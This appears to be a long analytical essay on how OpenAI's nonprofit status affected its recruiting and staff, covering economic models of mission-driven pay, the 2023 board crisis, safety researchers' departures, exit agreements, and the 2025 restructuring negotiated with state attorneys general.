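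The model also assumes that the assistant gets the same satisfaction from the project whoever owns the laboratory, so she always prefers the higher wage. This fits OpenAI badly, because some of its recruits seem to have thought that ownership would affect what happened to their work. Someone who believes that a company will misuse her research has a reason to accept a lower wage from a nonprofit, even if ten companies are bidding for her. Ghatak and Mueller deliberately left out this kind of concern to isolate the effect of people relying on each other's effort, and they acknowledge that including it would make their conclusions less gloomy.

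OpenAI's founders also cared too much about success for the mechanism to work. In the model, nonprofit status lowers wages only if it leads staff to believe that the boss will let a project fail. If he values success enough to rescue the project without any profit, he will always step in, and giving up profits changes nothing. It is hard to imagine Sutskever letting an important project fail because a colleague had slacked. The saving that Ghatak and Mueller describe probably never existed at OpenAI, and any wage discount from its nonprofit status came from trust.

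Their argument about competition still matters because it implies that a nonprofit employer cannot rely on idealists having nowhere else to work. It can pay less than its rivals only while candidates think it will do something with their work that those rivals will not.

### How recruiting value falls

Under the rule given earlier, the recruiting value of nonprofit status is θ(pN − pF), where θ is the annual pay a candidate would give up for work that serves the mission, and pN and pF are her estimates of the probability that the nonprofit and its rival, respectively, will stay true to the mission. The table holds θ at $400,000 a year and varies only these probabilities.

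| What the candidate believes | pN | pF | Recruiting value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit is much more trustworthy | 0.9 | 0.2 | $280,000 |
| Investors have weakened the nonprofit's commitment | 0.5 | 0.2 | $120,000 |
| The rival has also become as trustworthy as that | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0 |
| The rival has become more trustworthy | 0.5 | 0.6 | −$40,000 |

Commercial funding mainly affects pN. Investors need a return, and the pressure to provide one can begin early. In March 2019 OpenAI said that it could create the most value by developing new technology, "not commercial products", and that it hoped to build safe artificial general intelligence before working out how to make a return. But by 2020, according to its later account, it had to show that its technology could bring in revenue before it could raise more capital, so it built its first product.

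By December 2024, OpenAI was describing some of its own safeguards as obstacles. It said that investors now needed "conventional equity" and that its structure did not allow the board to consider directly the interests of those who would finance the mission. In 2019, that restriction had been much of the structure's appeal to recruits. A candidate who had watched this change might well lower her estimate of pN from 0.9 to 0.5, even while the nonprofit remained legally in charge.

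She might also lower it if she learned that a conversion was likely. Someone who saw Brockman's timetable in July 2017 would have had good reason to do so. Existing staff probably knew more than applicants did. In September 2017, Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever had kept the whole team informed, and that almost everyone had since heard that the for-profit was not happening.

The nonprofit can also lose its advantage without changing, because pF may rise. If both employers are at 0.5, the candidate would still give up $200,000 a year for the mission at either one. But she has no reason to prefer the nonprofit, so she will go to a rival that offers slightly more money.

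Rising pay elsewhere does not reduce the recruiting value of nonprofit status, but it can leave that value too small to make up the difference in pay. A nonprofit that pays $500,000 and has a recruiting value of $280,000 can compete with offers of up to $780,000. If a rival offers $1.5 million, the nonprofit has to pay $1.22 million or lose the candidate. At its old salary, it could attract only people whose θ was above $1.4 million, and there may be very few of them.

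Equity makes recruiting much harder for a pure nonprofit. Brockman acknowledged at the trial that he held a $30 billion stake in OpenAI without having invested anything, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*. Someone who gave up $280,000 a year for forty years would sacrifice $11.2 million, and Brockman's stake is worth about 2,700 times that. He is a founder, and nobody could have expected such a sum in 2015. But once researchers have seen what shares in a successful lab can be worth, an employer that cannot offer any asks for a far larger sacrifice than OpenAI asked of its first recruits.

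### The case for taking the money

A defender of the 2019 change could accept most of this and still think the change helped OpenAI recruit. Even if nonprofit status makes candidates willing to take a lower salary, the employer must still be able to afford that salary. If OpenAI was losing candidates almost entirely over pay, as Brockman believed, more trust would not have brought them in, but equity might have.

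Commercial funding may also make it more believable that a lab will achieve its mission. The rule assumes that a lab that keeps to its mission will achieve something, but Sutskever thought that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A researcher who wanted to influence how AI developed might have thought it a waste of time to join a lab that kept to its mission but had no computers. Suppose she gives the pure nonprofit a 90% chance of keeping to its mission but only a 30% chance of being able to do important work, which gives it a 27% chance of doing both. For the commercially funded version, the figures might be 50% and 80%, which give a 40% chance of both. If an ordinary rival has an 18% chance of both, the pure nonprofit's advantage is worth $36,000 a year to her and the commercially funded version's is worth $88,000. With these numbers, taking investors'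 money makes OpenAI more attractive to her even though it makes OpenAI less trustworthy.

The argument that a lab needs commercial funding to pursue its mission is strongest when the lab has little money. Once the lab has enough computers to do important work, further investment adds less to its chances of success, but each new group of investors may want something in return. The argument also depends on the lab using its resources for the mission, which the candidate is unsure about.

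New staff may not care about the legal form. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI's goal and mission would "increasingly be a superpower as AGI grows near", and he may have been right. If researchers come to see the work as more urgent, θ rises, and people may join for the mission without asking who owns the shares. Those who applied after March 2019 could read about the capped-profit company before accepting an offer, so few of them can have felt misled. The people most likely to object were those who had taken lower pay from the original nonprofit and those who now decided not to apply, whom OpenAI could not easily count.

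## What OpenAI's staff did as investors gained weight, 2020 to 2024

Most of the evidence about OpenAI's early hiring comes from its founders. After 2020 the choices of ordinary staff are easier to see, because some resigned over the lab's direction and nearly all once threatened to quit. The nonprofit kept legal control throughout these years, but investors mattered more and more. Hao told Democracy Now! that Microsoft alone put in $13 billion.

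### The departures that led to Anthropic

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. He had helped build the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve more research and less product development. According to To Vima, whose account draws on interviews with people at OpenAI and Anthropic, Amodei's sister Daniela and nearly a dozen others also left, including Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. The group founded Anthropic.

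Accounts differ on whether Microsoft's investment caused the split at OpenAI that led to Anthropic. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a press report in which two people familiar with the split said it followed disagreements about direction after Microsoft's first $1 billion. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei says it is false that he left over the Microsoft deal or because he disliked commercialisation, and points out that he was involved in commercialising GPT-3. He says he cared about how a lab commercialised its work, and whether safety was more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He made that remark while explaining why he had left, though he did not directly accuse OpenAI of using safety this way.

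His other explanations concern the people in charge. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he says that OpenAI's founders claimed they would build the technology in the right way, but that its leadership did not seem to take this seriously. The Decoder quotes him as saying that it is futile to work for someone "whose motivations are not sincere". In June 2026 he gave much the same answer, asking why anyone would argue with people they did not trust and whose vision they did not share (Business Today, 2026).

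One of his complaints does touch on OpenAI's formal commitments. OpenAI's charter promised that if another careful, well-intentioned project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a *New Yorker* investigation into what happened to this promise during the Microsoft negotiations of 2019. Amodei put it at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing in June, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. (Altman says he does not remember their confrontation about it.)

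The nonprofit controlled OpenAI when the deal was made. A ban on paying out profits does not stop managers from weakening a promise in return for money and computers. But Amodei stayed another eighteen months, which supports his claim that the deal alone did not make him leave.

There were also personal quarrels. To Vima traces them to a 2016 debate in the San Francisco house that Amodei shared. Brockman thought AI's developers should tell the whole American public what was coming, while Amodei preferred to tell the government first about sensitive matters. In 2017 Musk asked for a list of what each employee had contributed, and OpenAI then fired 10% to 20% of its 60 staff, which Amodei thought needlessly cruel. He later felt that Altman and Brockman took too much credit for his work, and he fought to keep Brockman from working on the language models. When Altman came to his house in late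 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. He was asking for more power, but his wish to report to the nonprofit's board suggests that he still saw some use in it.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that divided AI companies into "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, and "public-good" companies, which research the dangers and opportunities of AI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. He classed OpenAI as a market company even though a nonprofit controlled it, so he was classifying companies by what they did rather than by their legal form.

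The new company was a public benefit corporation, with shareholders. That would be a strange choice if its founders had left because OpenAI was not nonprofit enough, although they also needed capital and may have had little alternative. They seem to have decided that a for-profit company they ran was more likely to serve the mission than a nonprofit-controlled company run by Altman. Amodei's later statements deserve some caution, since he now competes with OpenAI for researchers. His 2020 farewell to colleagues was much warmer and stressed that they all shared the same goal, but it may not be candid either, because OpenAI published it and few people criticize their employer when they leave.

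### Profit units and a pending share sale

From 2019, OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units. Each unit entitled the holder to a share of the company's future profits, up to a cap. Many staff received more in units than in salary. They could turn the units into cash only when OpenAI organised a sale to outside investors, known as a tender offer.

In November 2023 OpenAI was about to complete a sale of employees' units that valued the company at $86 billion, roughly three times its value in a sale earlier that year. A researcher whose units had been worth $1 million at the earlier price could expect about $3 million. According to Hao, the sale depended on Altman, and some staff may already have committed the money to house deposits.

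The units gave staff more to lose from a decision by the nonprofit's board. In 2016, a researcher who disagreed with the board risked a salary she could easily replace. By 2023, she might have had most of her wealth in a company the board could damage overnight.

### The board dismisses Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. In 2019 OpenAI had advertised this kind of board power to recruits as a safeguard for the mission. The board said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*) and gave no examples.

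Witnesses at the 2026 trial criticised Sam Altman's conduct. Sutskever, who was on the board, had collected evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Helen Toner, another director, described a pattern of behaviour that included resisting the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Mira Murati testified that when she was chief technology officer, Altman wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Altman rejected the accusations of dishonesty.

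Most staff knew nothing of this in November 2023, but they did hear from Altman's side. According to Piedmont Exedra, Tasha McCauley, a director who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that the board had received reports of him and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup".

By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to Brockman, who had resigned in protest. It told their colleagues they could come too, and a Microsoft executive soon said it would match their pay. OpenAI's staff then wrote to the board, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. Altman was back within a week, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

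### Why more than 700 people signed

Money is the simplest explanation. The share sale would have paid some staff millions of dollars, and Altman's dismissal put it at risk. Microsoft's promise to match staff pay made their threat to leave more credible, but it did not clearly cover the units they had already earned, so bringing Altman back was the safest way to protect those units.

Some staff were presumably loyal to Altman, who had led the company through the success of ChatGPT. But loyalty cannot explain everyone's signature. Sutskever signed even though he had voted to remove Altman. Murati also signed, although she had discussed his removal with Sutskever, according to Calcalist.

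Staff also had reason to distrust the decision itself. The board had dismissed a successful chief executive without warning and would not say what he had done. Staff complained in their letter that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. The directors were correct, because the nonprofit board's duty was to humanity and not to staff or investors, as every employee had agreed in writing. But that duty did not explain why the board had dismissed the chief executive, and staff had not heard a good reason for it.

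Sutskever testified that he signed to try to save the company from destruction. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* reports that he called his reversal a "Hail Mary". According to Calcalist, he had deliberately avoided the internet over the weekend and did not know at first about the staff revolt or Microsoft's plans. Meanwhile, the remaining directors had discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever gave his explanation two and a half years later, and his very large stake also gave him a financial reason to save the company. But the explanation fits what he did, since he changed sides only when the company seemed likely to collapse.

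Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, gave a similar reason. According to Sarkari Forms, she testified that she signed the letter because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She believed Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating. Employees could therefore sign the same letter whether they cared mostly about the mission or the share sale.

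The number of signatures also overstates how many people thought the board was wrong, because each new signature made it harder for the next person to refuse. Suppose a researcher privately agreed with the board but expected 600 of her colleagues to leave. By refusing to sign, she would help keep in place a board with hardly anyone left to govern. She might also have to explain her refusal to those colleagues if Altman returned.

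Fear that the company would collapse probably best explains why staff signed the letter, because nearly all of them had reason to fear it, whatever they most wanted to protect. The share sale helps explain why they acted so fast. The two motives could have been separated only if circumstances had been different, for example if a buyer had guaranteed the sale whoever was in charge.

The letter is also weaker evidence against nonprofit control than it first seems. Staff demanded new directors but did not ask for the end of the nonprofit, which stayed in control afterwards. But they showed that the nonprofit's most important safeguard would not work without their support. McCauley had joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a structure that she thought could resist pressure from investors, but in 2023 the most effective pressure came from the staff.

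### Why the board's legal power failed

A nonprofit has no owners, nobody can take it over, and its directors usually choose their own successors. Glaeser (2002) argues in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* that staff therefore gain much more influence than they would in a for-profit firm, and that nonprofits often come to resemble workers' cooperatives as they grow richer.

In Glaeser's model, a number X describes how the organisation does its work. Donors would like X to be 0 and staff would like it to be 1. A hospital with a low X might concentrate on treating the poor, and one with a high X on the research that interests its doctors. The manager, who stands for the chief executive and the board together, chooses X and the amount of output, N, to maximise

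f(N) − g|X − X<sub>M</sub>| − C(1 − X).

The first term is the satisfaction he gets from output. The second is his dislike of departing from his own preference, X<sub>M</sub>. The last is the trouble staff cause him when they do not get their way, for example by obstructing his plans or criticising him to newspapers, and C measures how much trouble they can cause. He must also balance the budget, so if he moves towards the staff's preference and donors give less, output falls.

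Suppose C is worth $2 million to the manager, and raising X from 0.4 to 0.7 would cost the organisation $1 million in donations. Apart from his own preference, the change would spare him trouble he would pay $600,000 to avoid. If the nonprofit is poor, losing the donations might close its main programme, which he would mind as much as losing $900,000 of his own money, so he refuses. If it is rich, he might mind the lost donations only as much as losing $200,000 of his own, so he gives in.

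American universities are Glaeser's best example. Around 1900, Stanford dismissed the economist E. A. Ross because his left-wing views annoyed Jane Stanford, its sole trustee. Ross attacked the university's president in the press, and other economists investigated the case. He did not get his job back, but professors elsewhere used the same tactics. Universities also grew richer, and by 1970 tenure was almost universal. Glaeser notes that no major for-profit industry has anything like it. A company's shareholders can reward a chief executive for profits, which gives him a reason to withstand angry staff.

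OpenAI's staff could cause serious trouble because they had rare skills, a rich company was ready to hire them all at once, and the press was following the dispute hour by hour. Although the board could legally dismiss anyone, it could not stop people from leaving, and an AI lab that loses its researchers has little left besides computers, most of which it rents.

The model does not fit OpenAI perfectly. It treats the board and the chief executive as one person. At OpenAI they were on opposite sides, and the staff backed the chief executive. Glaeser also expects a nonprofit that depends on outsiders for money to pay less attention to its staff, and OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft. But he assumes that funders and staff want different things. OpenAI's units gave staff the same financial interest as the investors, so in November 2023 the company's reliance on outside money strengthened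 the staff rather than restraining them as it might have.

Glaeser thinks the harm from staff influence is usually modest. Boards can easily see salaries, so professors and doctors have mostly used their influence to get more interesting work rather than higher pay. OpenAI's units, however, offered staff a reward much closer to an owner's. Glaeser also points out that staff often believe in the mission, so a nonprofit that listens to them is not necessarily betraying it. Campbell's reason for signing is an example.

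His model also offers another explanation for low pay at nonprofits, which is that some staff who value influence over their work will accept lower wages to get it. Let B be what a worker would pay to have everything done her way, and σ the share of that benefit the employer can recover through lower wages. With influence X, her pay falls by σBX. If B is $50,000, X is 0.5 and σ is 0.6, her influence is worth $25,000 to her and she accepts $15,000 less in pay for it. OpenAI's first researchers may have given up some of their pay for a say in a small lab, which they could value even if they didn't trust the board.

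Staff still had influence after Altman's return. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe another clash that the staff won, this time against Brockman. People with scarce skills might have similar power at an ordinary company, so the nonprofit's weak governance probably explains only part of the staff's influence.

### The safety researchers resign

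Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, resigned the same week. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to work on keeping highly capable AI under human control, it invited researchers to join and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike wrote on Twitter that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". The promise had also been a recruiting tool, and the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI took no visible steps to enforce it.

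Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned in April because he no longer expected OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports that by August he was saying nearly half of the staff who worked on AI's long-term risks had left within several months. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* notes that people who resigned often blamed changes in the company's culture and too little investment in safety.

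Campbell's testimony gives the fullest account of one person's reasons for joining and leaving. She said OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity had attracted her, but she saw the company become less interested in research and more in products. After Altman's return, she worried that the new directors had less safety experience than those they replaced. In late 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied how prepared the world was for artificial general intelligence. It offered the members a chance to find other jobs in the company, but about half of them left. Campbell could not find a job there doing the work she cared about, and she thought the mission would be difficult to achieve without that work.

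OpenAI's defenders argue that it needed commercial funding to pay for computers. Asked about this under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". For a researcher with her view, more investment does not make a lab much more likely to succeed, so it cannot make up for a loss of trust.

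Not everyone who left had lost trust. John Schulman, one of the original researchers, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on AI safety research, and said OpenAI's leaders had supported that work. Miles Brundage, who led Campbell's team, wanted more independence and more freedom to publish.

As in 2020, few of these people gave OpenAI's legal form as a reason for leaving. They cited computing power, safety work, publishing and the people in charge. Campbell came closest, but her doubts were about who sat on the board, not what kind of organisation it governed. Staff may still have cared about the nonprofit when they joined. By the time they left, they had learned much more about OpenAI's commitment to the mission from years of seeing how it behaved than they could have learned from its legal form.

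### Exit agreements that kept critics quiet

Far more people may have lost trust than said so. When staff joined OpenAI, they signed papers that required them to sign a release within sixty days of leaving. If they refused, OpenAI could cancel their units, including vested ones, which they had already earned. The release barred them for life from criticising the company and from revealing that they had agreed to this. The news site Vox made the terms public in May 2024.

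A researcher who leaves with vested units worth $2 million might think that OpenAI has abandoned its mission, and be willing to give up $300,000 to say so. She would still sign the non-disparagement agreement and keep quiet, because refusing could cost her the full $2 million. Kokotajlo was unusual in refusing to sign even though he expected to lose units that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

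Job candidates cannot see the criticism that such terms prevent. Suppose 100 people leave a lab, 40 of them because they no longer trust it, and 38 of those 40 sign the agreement. A candidate who doesn't know about the agreement hears from two critics and concludes that nearly everyone left amicably. If she therefore puts the chance that the lab will stay true to its mission at 0.7 instead of 0.5, and she would give up $400,000 a year for work that truly served the mission, she overvalues the lab's nonprofit status by $80,000 a year.

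The terms also became more effective as the company succeeded. At a valuation of $86 billion, the units were worth about three times as much as they had been earlier in 2023, which raised the financial reward for staying silent by the same proportion. The equity OpenAI had introduced partly to attract staff then discouraged them from warning others.

After the report in Vox, Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. The company told former staff it would not cancel their vested units. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released people who had already accepted it, except those it had also promised not to criticise. In June it said former staff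 could sell their units on the same terms as current staff, which removed another possible way to punish critics.

These changes let more people speak, and some later set out their criticisms in court filings. But the changes came too late to inform earlier recruits. A threat that OpenAI never carried out could still keep people quiet, since nobody could have been sure in advance that OpenAI wouldn't act on it. A candidate who learned of the old terms would also have had to reconsider every quiet departure before May 2024, because she could no longer tell from a person's silence whether they had been content.

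### OpenAI kept growing

OpenAI kept hiring despite this. It had about 100 staff when it announced the capped-profit company in March 2019, about 770 during the crisis of November 2023, and more than 1,700 by September 2024. The table's last column assumes that nobody from the original nonprofit had left, so the true shares were lower.

| Date | Approximate number of staff | Largest possible share hired before the capped-profit company |
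|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 100 | 100% |
| November 2023 | 770 | 13% |
| September 2024 | 1,700 | 6% |

At least 87% of the staff in November 2023 had therefore joined an organisation that already had investors and offered equity. Most of them were unlikely to defend the board as the guardian of a nonprofit they had never worked for. The change in attitudes since 2015 may owe as much to new hires as to earlier employees changing their minds.

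OpenAI more than doubled its staff in the ten months after the board failed to remove Altman, even as many of its safety researchers resigned. By then it could offer recruits equity, access to huge computers and work on a product used by well over 100 million people, and it evidently did not need to be a pure nonprofit to fill its jobs.

It is harder to say whether nonprofit control still helped, because the nonprofit remained in charge throughout and these figures do not show how OpenAI would have grown without it. Headcount could also have risen if trust fell and the company made up for it with more generous pay. Earlier growth had been slower than OpenAI's leaders wanted. In 2018 Brockman had hoped to have 900 people by the end of 2020, and OpenAI was still short of that almost three years later, after ChatGPT had made it famous.

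Headcount also gives every employee equal weight. The people who left over safety were a small part of the staff, but they were among those who cared most about the mission and so were most likely to have accepted lower pay for it. By August 2024, only three of OpenAI's eleven founders remained. Hiring more than 900 people in ten months does not show that OpenAI could replace someone like Sutskever, or that the researchers he once attracted would still have applied.

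## Whether staff can hold an employer to its nonprofit promise

Some former OpenAI employees tried to stop it from giving up nonprofit control. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan for a public benefit corporation to run the business while the nonprofit became a separate charity with shares in the corporation. On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge to consider a brief against the plan in Musk's lawsuit. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) lists their names, including Daniel Kokotajlo's, and notes that most had worked on AI safety or policy.

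### What OpenAI told recruits

The twelve wrote that OpenAI staff often told candidates how its governance differed from that of "competitors such as Google or Anthropic", and presented this as an important reason to join. All Global News' *Ex-OpenAI Staffers Oppose For-Profit Transition* quotes this passage and also describes a staff meeting in late 2020, where Altman reportedly stressed that the nonprofit's oversight was essential for putting safety and broad benefit ahead of short-term profit. Amodei and his colleagues were leaving at about that time, so Altman had good reason to reassure the remaining staff.

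OpenAI reportedly stressed its nonprofit status most with candidates who worried about AI safety. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, some turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed nonprofit oversight would keep OpenAI's work ethical.

Decisions to turn down Anthropic are more informative than decisions to turn down Google, which differed from OpenAI in many ways. Anthropic had a similar mission, worked on similar models and employed many of the same kind of people, so someone who chose OpenAI over Anthropic because of OpenAI's nonprofit oversight valued something close to the legal form itself. The reports do not give how many people did this or how much pay they refused, so they could have given up a lot or nothing.

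OpenAI was a lab with no commercial business when its first recruits joined. The twelve worked there between 2018 and 2024, and for most of that time it already had investors and offered equity. The promise they described was therefore mainly that a nonprofit would control the business.

In a separate declaration, Todor Markov, one of the twelve, more harshly accused OpenAI of using its charter as "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent", and said the charter did nothing to restrain the company's growth. He came to this view after the dispute over exit agreements, when Altman denied knowing about terms that carried his signature. Markov reasoned that someone who lied about that was probably also lying about the charter, and the restructuring plan strengthened his belief.

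That is an inference about motives, and the same events also fit a less deliberate explanation. OpenAI's leaders may have believed in the charter when they published it in 2018 and later abandoned parts of it as they needed more money. A researcher who took lower pay loses about as much either way, but whether the leaders believed in the charter when they published it would matter a great deal in court.

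Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not respond directly to his claims about Altman. It said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that it was adopting the same legal form as Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked. The comparison with Anthropic is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a responsible lab must be a nonprofit, but it does not answer the complaint about recruitment, because Anthropic had been a public benefit corporation from the start and its staff had joined on those terms.

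Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief, writing that it contained "factual assertions" and did not help with the legal issues. She was ruling on requests to dismiss Musk's claims, a stage at which a judge mostly asks whether the law would support a claim if the alleged facts were true. She did not decide whether the twelve were right, and no lawyer cross-examined them on the brief's account of recruiting. A year later, Rosie Campbell testified that the mission had attracted her, but that is weaker evidence about the legal form.

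### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

American law relies mainly on state attorneys general to protect a charity's purpose, because a nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue its directors for cheating them, and the people it exists to help may be too numerous or too loosely defined to sue. OpenAI's beneficiaries, for example, are all of humanity. OpenAI answers to two attorneys general, because it is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California.

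Delaware's Supreme Court said in 1991 that directors of a charity with a specific purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI staff, relied on that ruling when it asked the attorneys general to stop the company's restructuring. The duty protects the charity's purpose, so employees benefit from it only if they want the same thing.

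A few other people can sometimes sue, but an ordinary employee is not normally one of them. A charity's directors can usually sue fellow directors who betray its purpose. Donors generally cannot sue just because they dislike what a charity has become, but they may be able to if they attached conditions to their gifts, and some state courts have been more willing to let them sue. California also allows its attorney general to authorise a private person to sue on the state's behalf.

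There are reasons to limit who can sue a charity. It has to defend itself with money that donors gave for its work, and a hospital with 5,000 employees will always have some who think it has strayed from its mission. But attorneys general have many charities to supervise and know little about what happens inside each one. Employees know much more but cannot sue, so usually the most useful thing they can do is tell an attorney general what they have seen.

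Some of the former OpenAI employees signed an open letter to the attorneys general less than two weeks after filing their brief. Fortune reports that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed it too. The letter quoted Altman's 2017 explanation of why OpenAI was a nonprofit: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders."

### Why a lower salary buys no legal right

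A researcher who accepts $350,000 from a nonprofit when she could earn $500,000 elsewhere may feel that she is owed something for the $150,000 she gave up, but she usually has no legal right to hold the employer to its nonprofit promise.

A contract covers what the two sides agreed to exchange, which in an employee's offer letter is her work for a salary, benefits and perhaps equity. The letter is unlikely to mention a higher salary she turned down to take the job, or to promise her anything in return for it. It may also state that it replaces whatever a recruiter told her. Most American employers can dismiss staff or change their future duties without giving a reason. If the organisation changes direction, her main remedy is to resign.

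Courts sometimes enforce a promise made outside a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result, but the promise has to be clear. A recruiter who says that nonprofit control is critical to the mission is describing the organisation as it stands, not clearly promising that it will never change. OpenAI also warned publicly in 2019 that it might update its arrangements.

A fraud claim might do better. California courts have allowed people to sue employers who lured them into jobs with promises they never meant to keep. Markov's accusation would matter here, because if OpenAI's leaders never meant to follow the charter, they deceived the people who joined because of it. A fraud claim over the original promise would probably fail if the leaders meant it at the time and later changed their minds. Proving what someone intended years ago is hard without their private messages,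 and few employees could afford the kind of lawsuit that made OpenAI's messages public.

She would also have to show how much she lost. She gave up $600,000 over four years, but in the earlier example only $50,000 a year of that, or $200,000 in total, was for nonprofit status. If her equity rose by $3 million over the same period, OpenAI could reply that she had gained more than she lost from the change she was suing over. Equity also gives staff a reason not to sue, since winning might reduce its value, as Markov feared.

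The agreement that put the charter ahead of staff's financial stakes limited what staff could demand from the company and, as OpenAI described it, gave them no power to make the company follow the charter.

A candidate could try to negotiate an enforceable right, such as a payment of $50,000 for each year worked if the nonprofit ever gives up control. If 500 people had this term and had worked for an average of four years, giving up control would cost the employer $100 million. That would compensate the staff and might deter a small lab, but it is only 0.02% of the value of a company worth $500 billion.

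### How the attorneys general changed the plan

Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have hired its own staff to pursue "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science", but it would have had no more power over OpenAI's business than any other minority shareholder. Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI seven months earlier, wrote that this was "not what I signed up for". The company was under pressure to go ahead because some of its funding depended on completing a restructuring by the end of 2025.

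On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all, though it still planned to remove the caps on profits. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, which reproduces Delaware's press release, says the new plan followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. Taylor also wrote that OpenAI made several changes because of its discussions with the two attorneys general. In a letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI (2025) still did not accept its critics' view of the law, maintaining that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations".

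It is hard to tell how much the former employees contributed. OpenAI reversed its plan within a month of their brief, but Jennings had begun her review the previous year, before OpenAI announced the plan. They probably added to existing pressure.

Bonta signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI on 27 October on behalf of the people of California. Jennings announced the next day that she would not object. According to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, she wanted to stop the pursuit of profit from diluting OpenAI's safety mission, keep the nonprofit in control, and make sure it got fair treatment in the deal. None of these aims concerned what OpenAI owed its staff. Employees are not parties to California's agreement, so if OpenAI breaks it, they will probably have to ask the attorney general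 to act.

### Which promises survived

The critics behind the open letter counted 20 concessions in the two states' terms. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with OpenAI's earlier structure and with the December 2024 plan. The table shows that comparison for the commitments most likely to have mattered to recruits.

| Commitment before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
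|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit controls the business | Ended | Survives in part: the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can block safety and security decisions |
| The mission comes before profit | Ended | Survives for safety and security decisions only |
| Profits above the caps go to the nonprofit | Not mentioned | Ended; the nonprofit has 26% of the shares and a right to more |
| The nonprofit governs artificial general intelligence once it exists | Not mentioned | Ended, apart from the powers in the first row |
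| OpenAI stops competing with a careful rival that is close to success, and helps it | Not mentioned | Survives as a principle, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |

A candidate who cared only about safety kept much of what the nonprofit promised. The company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security, while directors of a public benefit corporation would usually only have to balance those interests against others. The nonprofit's safety committee can also stop the release of a model. But the committee's powers depend on what counts as a safety decision, and the critics point out that lobbying, for example, is not explicitly included.

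The nonprofit also shares the power to dismiss the company's directors. Shareholders can remove them by a two-thirds vote, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a dismissal, the holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for it. This would be difficult to organise, but the shareholders who could do it include Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff.

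The end of the caps matters most if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable. OpenAI has not published the details of the caps, so suppose investors and staff could have received $1 trillion in total before the rest went to the nonprofit. If the company eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would receive $130 billion from its 26% stake, compared with about $10 billion from the roughly 2% stake it reportedly had before. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $2.6 trillion, compared with about $9 trillion under the caps. With these numbers, the nonprofit does better under the new arrangement until payouts reach about $1.35 trillion.

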